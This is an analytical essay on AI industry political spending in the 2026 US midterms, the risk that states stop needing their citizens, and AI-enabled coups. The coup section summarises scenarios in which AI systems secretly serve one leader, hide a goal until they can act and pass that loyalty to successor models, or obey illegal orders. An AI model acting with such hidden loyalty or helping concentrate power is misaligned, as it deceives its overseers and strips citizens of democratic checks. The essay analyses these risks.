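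Gilens and Page argued that people who get what they want only when richer people want it too do not control the result. That is true, but it is hard to show who has control when the two groups agree about 90 per cent of the time. Their affluent group is also a poor stand-in for the owners of AI companies, since a household needed an income of only about $146,000 in 2012 to belong to it. The results suggest some bias towards the well-off, which is much weaker than rule by a handful of people.

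In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argued that companies would give far more if contributions bought policy. Campaigns in the 1999–2000 election cycle cost about $3 billion, while the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. They reviewed around 40 earlier studies of votes in Congress, and in about three quarters of cases contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They concluded that most people give because they care about politics and want to take part, the same reasons they vote or volunteer.

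Since 2010, court decisions have allowed super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Yet political spending is still small compared with what is at stake for large firms. According to The Business Times, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla paid federal income tax of 4.9 per cent on their American profits in 2025, and would have owed $51 billion more at the 21 per cent rate. That difference gives an idea of what is at stake for them, though it doesn't show that they bought their tax treatment. The two main AI campaign networks spent less than $120 million in the whole 2026 election cycle.

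Low spending could also mean that influence is cheap. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan suggested in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013) that a donor can threaten to fund a politician's opponent. If the politician gives in, the donor never has to spend the money, so the accounts contain no record of the influence and a study of contributions and votes would miss it.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

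The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a plan that relied partly on such threats and was copied from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Under this model, described in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), a group builds a very large fund, spends it against candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and gives money to friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors.

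A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of the money went towards elections.

Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), so the side in favour of stricter rules spent more. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as the two networks together. Olson's collective action problem hardly exists for someone that rich. If Musk has about $1 trillion, he spent roughly 0.04 per cent of his wealth, equivalent to about $90 for a household with $200,000.

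Spending on lobbying was much lower, at least before these networks appeared. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023 (James O'Donnell, *MIT Technology Review*). In the 2026 cycle the Brockmans alone gave $50 million, primarily to Republican campaigns (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). This reverses the usual pattern. Cowgill and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the firms in their study that both lobbied and made contributions spent more on lobbying. Their data covered company committees subject to donation limits, whereas most of the named AI donors are individuals giving to committees without limits. Lobbying disclosures also leave out some attempts to influence policy. For example, Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went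 Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

The two AI networks concentrated on primaries, where parties choose their candidates. Leading the Future thought its money had more effect there because it could make little-known candidates familiar to voters and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two networks, including $21.3 million on one House seat in New York. By late October, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

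| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future about $8m against Alex Bores; Public First about $15m for him | Bores lost |
| North Carolina, Democratic primary | Public First over $1.6m for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won narrowly |
| South Carolina, Senate | Committees linked to Leading the Future $4.8m for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
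| Colorado's 8th district | Public First $0.6m against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina's 1st district | Leading the Future $0.5m for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter rules, $0.6m against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| California, Scott Wiener's House race | Public First $3m to a committee supporting Wiener (Democrat) | Wiener won |

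Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who helped write New York's AI safety law. Bores's supporters spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future did, although Miller and colleagues attribute his defeat to the technology industry's money. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the group kept out a prominent critic without getting an ally. The fight also hurt the group's fundraising. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said he would not give again.

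### How much the money mattered

Forty-one of the 48 candidates whom Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17. These figures are very weak evidence of whether the money worked, because Leading the Future mostly supported people who were going to win anyway. For example, if 40 of its 48 candidates had run in safe seats, where the favourite wins 95 per cent of the time, and the other eight in races with even odds, about 42 would have won even if the money had no effect.

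The industry did badly in competitive races, which are a better test. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve such races called by the morning after the election, and AI and cryptocurrency groups had backed the losing side in nine. Her count combines the two industries, though, and more than $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on losing sides was cryptocurrency money in one Ohio Senate race. The nine losses also include an Alabama House race where the AI money came from Public First, so the count does not isolate the groups that oppose regulation.

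Musk did worse. He spent about $224 million in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. But donors often spend most when their side is in trouble, so heavy spending can precede a defeat without causing it. Graham received 46.5 per cent of the vote in South Carolina, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If $4.8 million had gained her two percentage points, the advertising would have been fairly effective, but she would still have lost.

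Democrats took both chambers of Congress after many of them had campaigned against AI companies or data centres. Stan reports that voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In exit polls, two thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But people may exaggerate an issue's importance when a pollster asks about it directly, and HR NEWS noted just before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

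Living costs, corruption and the war in Iran also hurt Republicans, according to The Business Times. The swing extended to places where AI groups had spent very little. Kansas elected its first Democratic senator in 94 years, according to Hindustan Times' *Ken Paxton to Mike Collins* (2026), and White found only $81,000 of AI money in that race. Although the whole result shouldn't be read as a verdict on AI companies, it is strong evidence that spending the most doesn't guarantee a group the legislature it wants.

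Money might also influence legislation in ways that election results don't show, as when a legislator drops a bill for fear of an expensive campaign. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, saying that Leading the Future tried to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety. The midterms probably made such threats less credible. According to NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue much more than AI money. However, nobody has counted the bills that legislators never introduced or the clauses they softened after meeting a donor.

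Donors also cannot rely on the candidates they support to adopt their positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the largest beneficiaries of its spending, wants federal guardrails on AI.

Access to lawmakers may be more useful for stopping laws than for passing them. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature. Opponents can block such a bill with only 41 senators. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes. But the national law his side wants, which would override state AI laws, also needs 60 votes, and without it the states can keep regulating.

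Democrats also have wealthy donors in the technology industry. Radsch (2026), in *Voters Handed Congress a Mandate to Confront Corporate Power and Technofascism*, urges the party to choose leaders who will challenge technology companies and to resist depending on their money again. Her concern is reasonable, because a party that wins by attacking an industry may be more tempted by that industry's donations once it has power over the rules. Voters also pay less attention to committee work than to campaigns.

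### When AI companies oppose one another

In Olson's example, all the firms want the same rule. If a rule is instead worth $1 billion to some AI companies and would cost their rivals $800 million, each side has good reason to pay for its own $150 million campaign. Total spending doubles, but the campaigns may cancel out, leaving neither side with more influence. The amount of AI money in an election is therefore a poor measure of the industry's power. In the New York primary, the two networks spent around $23 million, and the seat went to someone neither had supported.

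The disagreement is also hard to explain if firms lobby only for profit. Some of Public First's donors worry about the dangers of AI and may want rules that would cost the companies money. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic can afford strict rules more easily than a small competitor can. Both motives can exist together, and campaign records aren't enough to tell them apart.

Rivalry between AI companies gives some protection against the moderate version of the concern about concentrated power, since politicians who offend one network can turn to the other. But both networks rely largely on technology wealth and want AI to succeed, and where the companies' interests coincide, they may face no well-funded opponent. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, supports a 50 per cent public stake in the largest AI companies. Shareholders in both OpenAI and Anthropic could lose heavily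 from that, and a joint campaign against it would resemble Olson's four firms much more closely than the New York primary did.

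## What happens to democracy if the state needs its citizens less

Voters in the 2026 midterms defeated several candidates whom AI investors had supported. Some researchers fear that votes could come to matter much less even if nobody bought or rigged an election. While rulers need citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, they have a practical reason to keep them reasonably content. If machines took over those roles, that reason would disappear, even if elections continued. A ruler with automated forces might also seize power outright, but votes could lose much of their influence without a coup.

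### Two versions of the argument

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. It argues that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money as taxpayers and employees, and they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes a varied economy gains when its citizens become more productive, so it builds schools and roads and runs courts that protect property. Companies offer engineers high pay and free meals for a similar reason. AI that could do almost any job would remove the financial motive. States could tax AI companies, companies could trade with one another, and neither would gain much from educating or employing most people.

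The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from such a resource and has little need to tax its people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same dependence but describes a broader change, in culture as well as the economy and the state. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need them to function. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this second kind of influence may matter more than elections, although we hardly notice it because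 no society has ever been without it.

They expect the change in government to look like an improvement at first. Crime and petty corruption might fall, and public services might get better. Politicians would still win elections and sign laws, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Citizens would struggle to follow or criticise the decisions. An oversight board might need more AI to check the AI. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, because each ministry or company hands over more decisions to keep up with rivals that gain an advantage by doing so.

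The two accounts differ over who ends up with power. Drago and Laine expect a small group of people to keep it, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think that company owners and ministers may lose control along with everyone else, as decisions pass to AI systems that work too fast for humans to supervise. That would be a disaster for democracy, but it would not be power concentration.

They also disagree about whether the state can fix the problem by sharing out the income from AI. Drago and Laine see good democratic institutions as one way to break the curse. Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution would move the danger from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes.

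*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a steady loss of human influence. The two may not go together for long, because AI companies need investors, customers, electricity and building permits, and people who are losing influence can still obstruct some of these. American voters did so in the midterms, when they rejected data centres in almost every local ballot measure. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that AI companies would use their growing wealth to shape both policy and public opinion, and that countries that held back would fall behind those that did not. Whether people would object in time therefore depends on speed as much as on incentives.

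### When a threat of revolt is credible

Nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote even though these new voters were likely to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain this with a mathematical model in which the elite extends the vote because it fears a revolution. The poor are the majority and can overthrow the elite, but a revolt destroys part of the economy, leaving less for them to share.

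Let E be the elite's share of income and D the share of output that a revolt would destroy. The poor have 1 − E of the original output without a revolt and 1 − D after one, so they gain from a revolt when E is greater than D.

Suppose the elite receives 60 per cent of income and a revolt would destroy 50 per cent of output. By revolting and taking what remained, the poor could increase their income from 40 to 50 per cent of the original total, so the elite has reason to worry. Now suppose automation raises the elite's share to 80 per cent and the losses from a revolt to 90 per cent. A revolt would cut the income of the poor from 20 per cent to 10, so they could no longer credibly threaten one, even though they would have more to complain about.

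| Situation | Elite's share (E) | Output destroyed (D) | Income of the poor without a revolt | Income of the poor after a revolt | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | 50% | 40 | 50 | Yes |
| Automation raises both | 80% | 90% | 20 | 10 | No |
| Automation raises only the elite's share | 80% | 50% | 20 | 50 | Yes |

The losses from a revolt could rise if owners could disable their data centres remotely, or if automated weapons made fighting far more destructive. But a factory that runs itself might be easier to take over, since it would keep working after its managers had fled. AI affects both what people would gain by revolting and what they would lose, so we cannot tell from the model whether the threat of revolt will grow or shrink.

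The model also assumes that every revolt succeeds. Suppose that in the first row of the table a revolt had an even chance of success, and that failure would reduce the income of the poor from 40 to 20. Their average income from revolting would be 35, so they would do better not to revolt. Better surveillance could therefore protect an elite by making revolts less likely to succeed, without changing E or D.

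A frightened elite might prefer to hand out money and keep its power. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that people may not believe the payments will continue. Revolt is possible only at certain times, such as when the poor are well organised, and the elite can stop paying once the danger has passed. In the example, the poor need an average of about 10 a year on top of their usual 40 to give up the chance of 50. If the danger arises in one year out of five, and the elite pays only in those years, it must pay about 50 each time out of its income of 60. If the danger arises in one year out of ten, it must pay about 100, which is more than its income. (These figures ignore that people value money less if it comes later.) The vote solves the problem because it lets the poor set taxes in the quiet years too.

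Workers who pose a constant threat can rely on continued payments, so they may get benefits instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this could help explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

British voters gained a good deal after Parliament widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to about 19 per cent in 1927, partly because of the First World War. Inequality in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1.

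However, the model is about how people gain the vote, and it assumes that nobody can take it away again. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that a government loses more by excluding people once they have voting rights and political parties. The fear about AI concerns countries where people already have both, so applying the model there requires an explanation of why the government would come to lose less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government loses less by restricting its citizens' rights if it no longer needs their cooperation. This explanation is plausible, but it is not part of the model.

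### How Europeans gained the vote

Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested whether fear of revolution led European governments to widen the franchise between 1820 and 1938. Riots and strikes at home are a poor measure of that fear, because the same political quarrels may produce both the unrest and the reform. They therefore counted revolutionary events in other countries, in some versions giving more weight to events nearby or in places with a related language. For example, British politics did not cause the French revolution of July 1830, but British newspapers were reporting it by 3 August. Lord Grey, who introduced the reform bill in Parliament the next year, said, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

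In twelve western European countries, an extra revolutionary event abroad increased the share of potential voters who could vote by just under two percentage points. If the threat of revolution stayed at that higher level, the increase would reach about 33 points in the long run, because a wider franchise tends to last. In a separate analysis of the timing of major reforms, one more event abroad roughly doubled the odds of a reform in the same year, which would raise a 4 per cent chance to about 8 per cent. The effect was smaller but still clear in a sample of 20 countries that included Russia and parts of the Balkans. Income, education and the growth of cities, which other theories treat as causes of democracy, made little difference.

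This is quite strong evidence that rulers shared power when they feared revolt. Revolutions abroad may also have spread democratic ideas among rulers, and no statistical adjustment can entirely rule that out. But the study doesn't test whether rulers shared power because they needed workers or taxpayers, and an elite can fear people whose work it doesn't need. If the historical evidence is a guide, AI's effect on democracy will depend most on whether citizens could still disrupt a government.

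The evidence on soldiers is weaker. The sociologist Morris Janowitz argued that mass conscription helped bring about democracy, because governments had to offer something to the men they sent to fight. Drago and Laine cite a much older example from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite held power. Iron later let rulers arm large numbers of infantry, and power and wealth spread more widely.

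Aidt and Jensen found that being at war increased the franchise by about four percentage points but had no significant effect on the timing of reforms. They measured war, which is only a rough substitute for conscription. Governments can also conscript people without giving them a say, as the Russian tsars did for generations, and women gained the vote without serving as conscripts. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably helped to widen the franchise, especially to women. If people have gained rights for reasons other than their usefulness or the danger they posed, they might also keep them for other reasons.

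### Oil money and democracy

Oil states offer a more direct test of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the research and concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. The effects of other resources were less well established.

Many of the studies behind this view compared countries that relied heavily on oil with countries that did not. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, thought such comparisons misleading. Bad government may itself cause reliance on oil, because a badly governed country may fail to develop other industries. Countries also differ in their histories in ways that are hard to measure. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time to see whether it became less democratic as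 it came to rely more on oil or minerals, and they found no such connection. Their published article of 2011 makes the same criticism.

In *The Big Oil Change* (2012), Andersen and Ross reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data, which start in 1800. In the version published in 2014, they report that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Their explanation is that governments in developing countries became able to capture their oil income during the 1970s. An average over two centuries could easily hide an effect that began so late. Their reading fits both sets of results, although splitting the data at a date chosen after the fact makes it easier to find a pattern.

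Even among autocracies, oil money has had very different effects. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how rulers judged the threats they faced. Several Gulf monarchies built welfare states in response to a credible danger of revolt.

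A ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still need them to stay quiet, and can provide public services in return. Omanis, for example, got hospitals but not democracy. Drago and Laine doubt that people could rely on such an arrangement under advanced AI, because rulers could detect opposition early and cut the services once they felt safe.

### How far AI income resembles oil income

AI resembles oil in that it takes a lot of capital, employs relatively few people and could leave a handful of companies and states in control of the income. But if Andersen and Ross are right, oil harmed democracy only once governments could collect the money. Most income from AI now goes to private companies. They may use it to influence governments, but that doesn't free governments from needing taxpayers.

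Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on all companies provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If other revenue stayed the same, company taxes would have to more than triple to provide 30 per cent of the total, and grow about 23-fold to provide 75 per cent. A collapse in wages would also raise companies' share by reducing income tax, but the government might then simply be poorer.

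Competition could also keep AI profits too small to fund a state. The four giant AI companies in Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045 would make about $400 billion in combined profit. A 21 per cent tax on that would raise $84 billion, less than a twentieth of what the US federal government spent even in 2000. A government that wanted to fund itself from AI would have to tax something other than profits, such as sales, land, energy or chips.

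Oil states can also sell to foreigners who earn wages, but if AI replaced workers everywhere, it is less clear who would buy what AI produced. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. Drago and Laine reply that companies and states could trade land, energy, chips and robots among themselves, while rich owners paid for projects such as settling Mars. Such an economy is possible in principle, but it would be very different from any that exists.

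In other ways, AI could be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its hospitals, ministries and army, whereas Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to take over that work. Oil also runs out, which is why Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries. A government with a permanent supply of AI labour would have less reason to do the same.

### What citizens would still have

People who lost their jobs could still vote. If the owners of AI received 80 per cent of national income, a 30 per cent tax on their share would raise 24 per cent of national income, and most voters would gain if the government shared out that revenue. Drago and Laine themselves list voting among the reasons governments care about people. Governments therefore wouldn't necessarily abandon people who were no longer economically useful.

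They reply that a country which taxed AI heavily to support its citizens might fall behind countries that spent the money on more AI. Voters also don't always use their power to tax, as California's rejection of the billionaire tax showed. These are good reasons to expect taxes to be lower than most people's interests would suggest, but not to expect a government to stop obeying the tax laws that voters choose, which would require someone to ignore an election or a court and get away with it.

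Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and it remains one of the world's most stable democracies. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden warns that other countries may find it hard to copy Norway, which already had decades of stable democracy, an honest civil service and an active press when it found oil.

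That warning matters less for other established democracies, including those where the leading AI companies are based. A more serious difficulty is that the Norwegian state has always needed its people. Around 70 per cent of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and people still staff its ministries and armed forces. Norway's experience is good evidence that a democracy can survive when the state has a large income from sources other than its people, but no country has yet tested whether democracy survives when the state needs hardly anyone.

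Pensioners are a different problem for the argument. Most do little or no paid work and would be of no use to an army, yet politicians are often afraid to cut their benefits because they vote. Evidently people don't have to be individually useful to the state to have political power. But pensioners live among workers the state needs, and most of those workers have parents and expect to draw a pension themselves. If hardly anyone worked, people without jobs would be a much larger bloc of voters, but they couldn't go on strike.

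Human work might also keep some of its value even if AI could do all of it better. Suppose an hour of computing can produce research worth $100 or do paperwork worth $20. While chips are scarce, their owner will use them for research and pay a person up to $20 to do the paperwork. If chips become so plentiful that an hour of computing costs $1, nobody will pay a person more than $1 for the same work. Wages would depend on how scarce computing remained as well as on what AI could do. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI might compete with people for land and energy, in which case even a steady wage would buy less food and housing.

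Some customers will want a human being regardless of the price. Many parents, for instance, would prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine answer that demand for teachers doesn't help if nobody has a reason to fund schools. This answer works better for autocracies than for democracies, where parents can give the government a reason by voting. To apply it to democracies, Drago and Laine have to assume that voters have already lost their influence, which is what they are trying to prove.

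Having a job doesn't guarantee political influence, though. If the people doing the paperwork in the example went on strike, the owner would lose at most $20 an hour, whereas nineteenth-century miners and railway workers could bring a country to a halt. A future workforce might earn a decent living from work that employers found useful but could easily do without.

### Jobs and wages so far

Workers have received around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. They say AI could push this share towards zero but do not claim that the fall has begun. A fall of one percentage point a year would still leave workers with half of national income after ten years and 30 per cent after thirty, and the full argument depends on a much larger or faster fall.

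In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP on millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. This gap has widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

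The 19 per cent is the gap between young people's employment in those occupations and in less exposed ones, not the share who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, for example, employment in the exposed ones would be about 89. Much of the gap could come from employers hiring fewer beginners.

It is also not certain that AI caused the gap. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), although the original study had tried to control for other economic shocks. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. American interest rates began rising in March of that year and ChatGPT appeared in November, so the timing fits both explanations. A widening gap between young people in different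 occupations is easier to attribute to AI than a general fall in hiring would be, but technology companies may have cut back on junior staff for other reasons. Brookings, a think tank, describes research on AI and jobs as being at a very early stage.

If AI is the main cause, the gap may be an early case of what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Employers have less reason to train beginners for work they expect AI to do soon, and young people have less reason to learn it. This could cause a shortage of experienced workers years later and lead employers to rely more on AI. The payroll data are consistent with this, but they would look much the same if employers found that AI could already do some beginners' tasks.

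The people affected so far are also a small part of the workforce. Suppose young workers in exposed occupations would have held 3 per cent of all jobs without the gap. A shortfall of 19 per cent would then be about 0.6 per cent of all jobs. That would be a serious problem for those workers and perhaps a warning to others. But far more jobs, probably a large majority, would have to be lost before a government could do without its citizens' work and the taxes they pay on it.

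## Rulers who no longer need officials and soldiers to agree

A ruler could escape democratic limits long before machines did most of a country's work. It might be enough to replace the soldiers, police officers and officials who carry out orders with machines, and they are a small part of the workforce. To arrest an opposition leader, a government needs people to sign the warrant, make the arrest and guard the cell, and any of them can refuse, resign or tell a journalist.

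In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB joined a group that detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. They formally commanded almost all of the country's soldiers, police and security agents. But the KGB's special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin and thousands of his supporters had gathered, and several senior officers stalled or took Yeltsin's side. The coup collapsed within three days.

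The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect other soldiers to join, because they want to avoid fighting one another. If so, a coup can fail because enough soldiers doubt that the rest will join it. Plotters would not face this problem with machines that obeyed one person.

A plot that needs fewer people usually has fewer ways to fail. Suppose each participant has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or leaking the plan, and one such person is enough to stop it. If participants decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is about 82 per cent with 20 people and less than 1 per cent with 500. In practice, people influence one another, so one refusal can set off many more, and fear can keep a whole regiment quiet.

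Refusal by officials and soldiers doesn't always protect democracy. Officials can obstruct the lawful policies of an elected government, and soldiers have overthrown many elected governments. Machines that reliably obeyed the law could reduce both problems, so it matters a great deal whether they would follow the law or the ruler when the ruler gives an illegal order.

### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

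Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, identifies three developments that would make coups easier.

The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader, which a developer could create by training AI systems to obey that person. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this to happen by default, because the public and the courts would scrutinise any AI that a government put into its army or ministries. They worry about governments acting under pressure. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which should come first, so in some situations the robots follow illegal orders, even if no one involved in buying them planned a coup.

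Such a workforce would also make a coup harder to reverse, because the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped.

The second development is hidden loyalty. An AI system that appears to serve the public could secretly work for one person. Company leaders are the most likely source of this danger because they control how their systems are trained, and the risk is greater if they have already replaced the employees who might notice. A compromised system that helped to build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them, and some of these might be used by the armed forces. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it, but these experiments don't show that a model could pass a military's tests and then carry out a complicated plan.

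The third development is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few executives or officials might have far better AI than anyone else for planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. Developers already hold back some of their best models, usually for safety reasons. Unlike the other two, this development doesn't require the government to have put AI into its own institutions first. The group also wouldn't need to defeat a whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

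### The capabilities this would take

All three depend on AI far more capable than anything available in 2025, as Forethought acknowledges. Davidson and his co-authors mean systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, public administration, persuasion, cyber attack and weapons development, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers.

One estimate is that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run between one and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a person, if each copy used no more computation than a human brain. Since each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. If the estimate is even roughly right, the shortage of willing helpers that has stopped many would-be rulers would disappear, at least for office work. But the estimate covers only how many copies a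 company could run if such a system existed.

Automation of physical work is further off. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but it says that matching people at every physical task would require major technical progress. Hacking is probably the closest of the abilities on the report's list, given what Anthropic's Mythos model could do by the spring of 2026. That winter, Anthropic was still telling the Pentagon that its Claude models were not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on their own.

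A coup by robot soldiers is a future possibility, but a leader already in office could gain a good deal from much weaker AI systems.

### The slower route through elected office

In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems will take over work throughout the government. The systems must put the president's instructions first and make only minimal checks that an order is legal. Officials resign in protest, but the president goes ahead, and the courts allow it. Mass resignations normally embarrass a government and make it hard to run the country, but here they would remove officials whom the president would otherwise have to dismiss.

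A president could use AI to concentrate power without any single step amounting to a coup. AI could help the president look for gaps in constitutional safeguards, write better propaganda or decide which opponents to investigate. Each action might be legal, or at least arguably legal, and the courts might take years to rule.

A government that could use AI for most of the reading and listening in surveillance would need far fewer people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or roughly one for every 180 people. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million. Hiring them would be expensive and impossible to hide, and some would object to spying on their neighbours.

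The best-known evidence that AI helps rulers control the public comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of government contracts for facial-recognition AI with data on local unrest since the early 2010s. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after local unrest. To test whether it worked, they used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on days with good weather. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more facial-recognition AI.

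Using the weather makes it harder to argue that officials had bought AI in places that were calming down anyway. However, the data on unrest come from news reports, which could miss censored protests. The study also found that companies with these contracts later developed more software, for both commercial customers and the government, and became more likely to export their products. Spending on political control therefore helped to pay for innovation, some of which other governments could then buy.

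This is good evidence that facial recognition can help police discourage protest when nobody stops them from using it for that purpose. It is much weaker evidence about whether police in a democracy could do the same, because none of the local governments in the study faced competitive elections or independent courts. An elected government with similar aims would have to overcome opposition from judges, journalists and some of its own police, and would still need people to make the arrests.

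### What Anthropic refused and what the government did

If AI takes over work from soldiers and officials, the power to refuse may pass to the companies that build it. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has tested what happens when a company refuses. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed.

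Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, among other uses. That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. The concern about surveillance matters more for democracy, because a government might be able to carry out such surveillance legally.

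On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions, but the company still refused.

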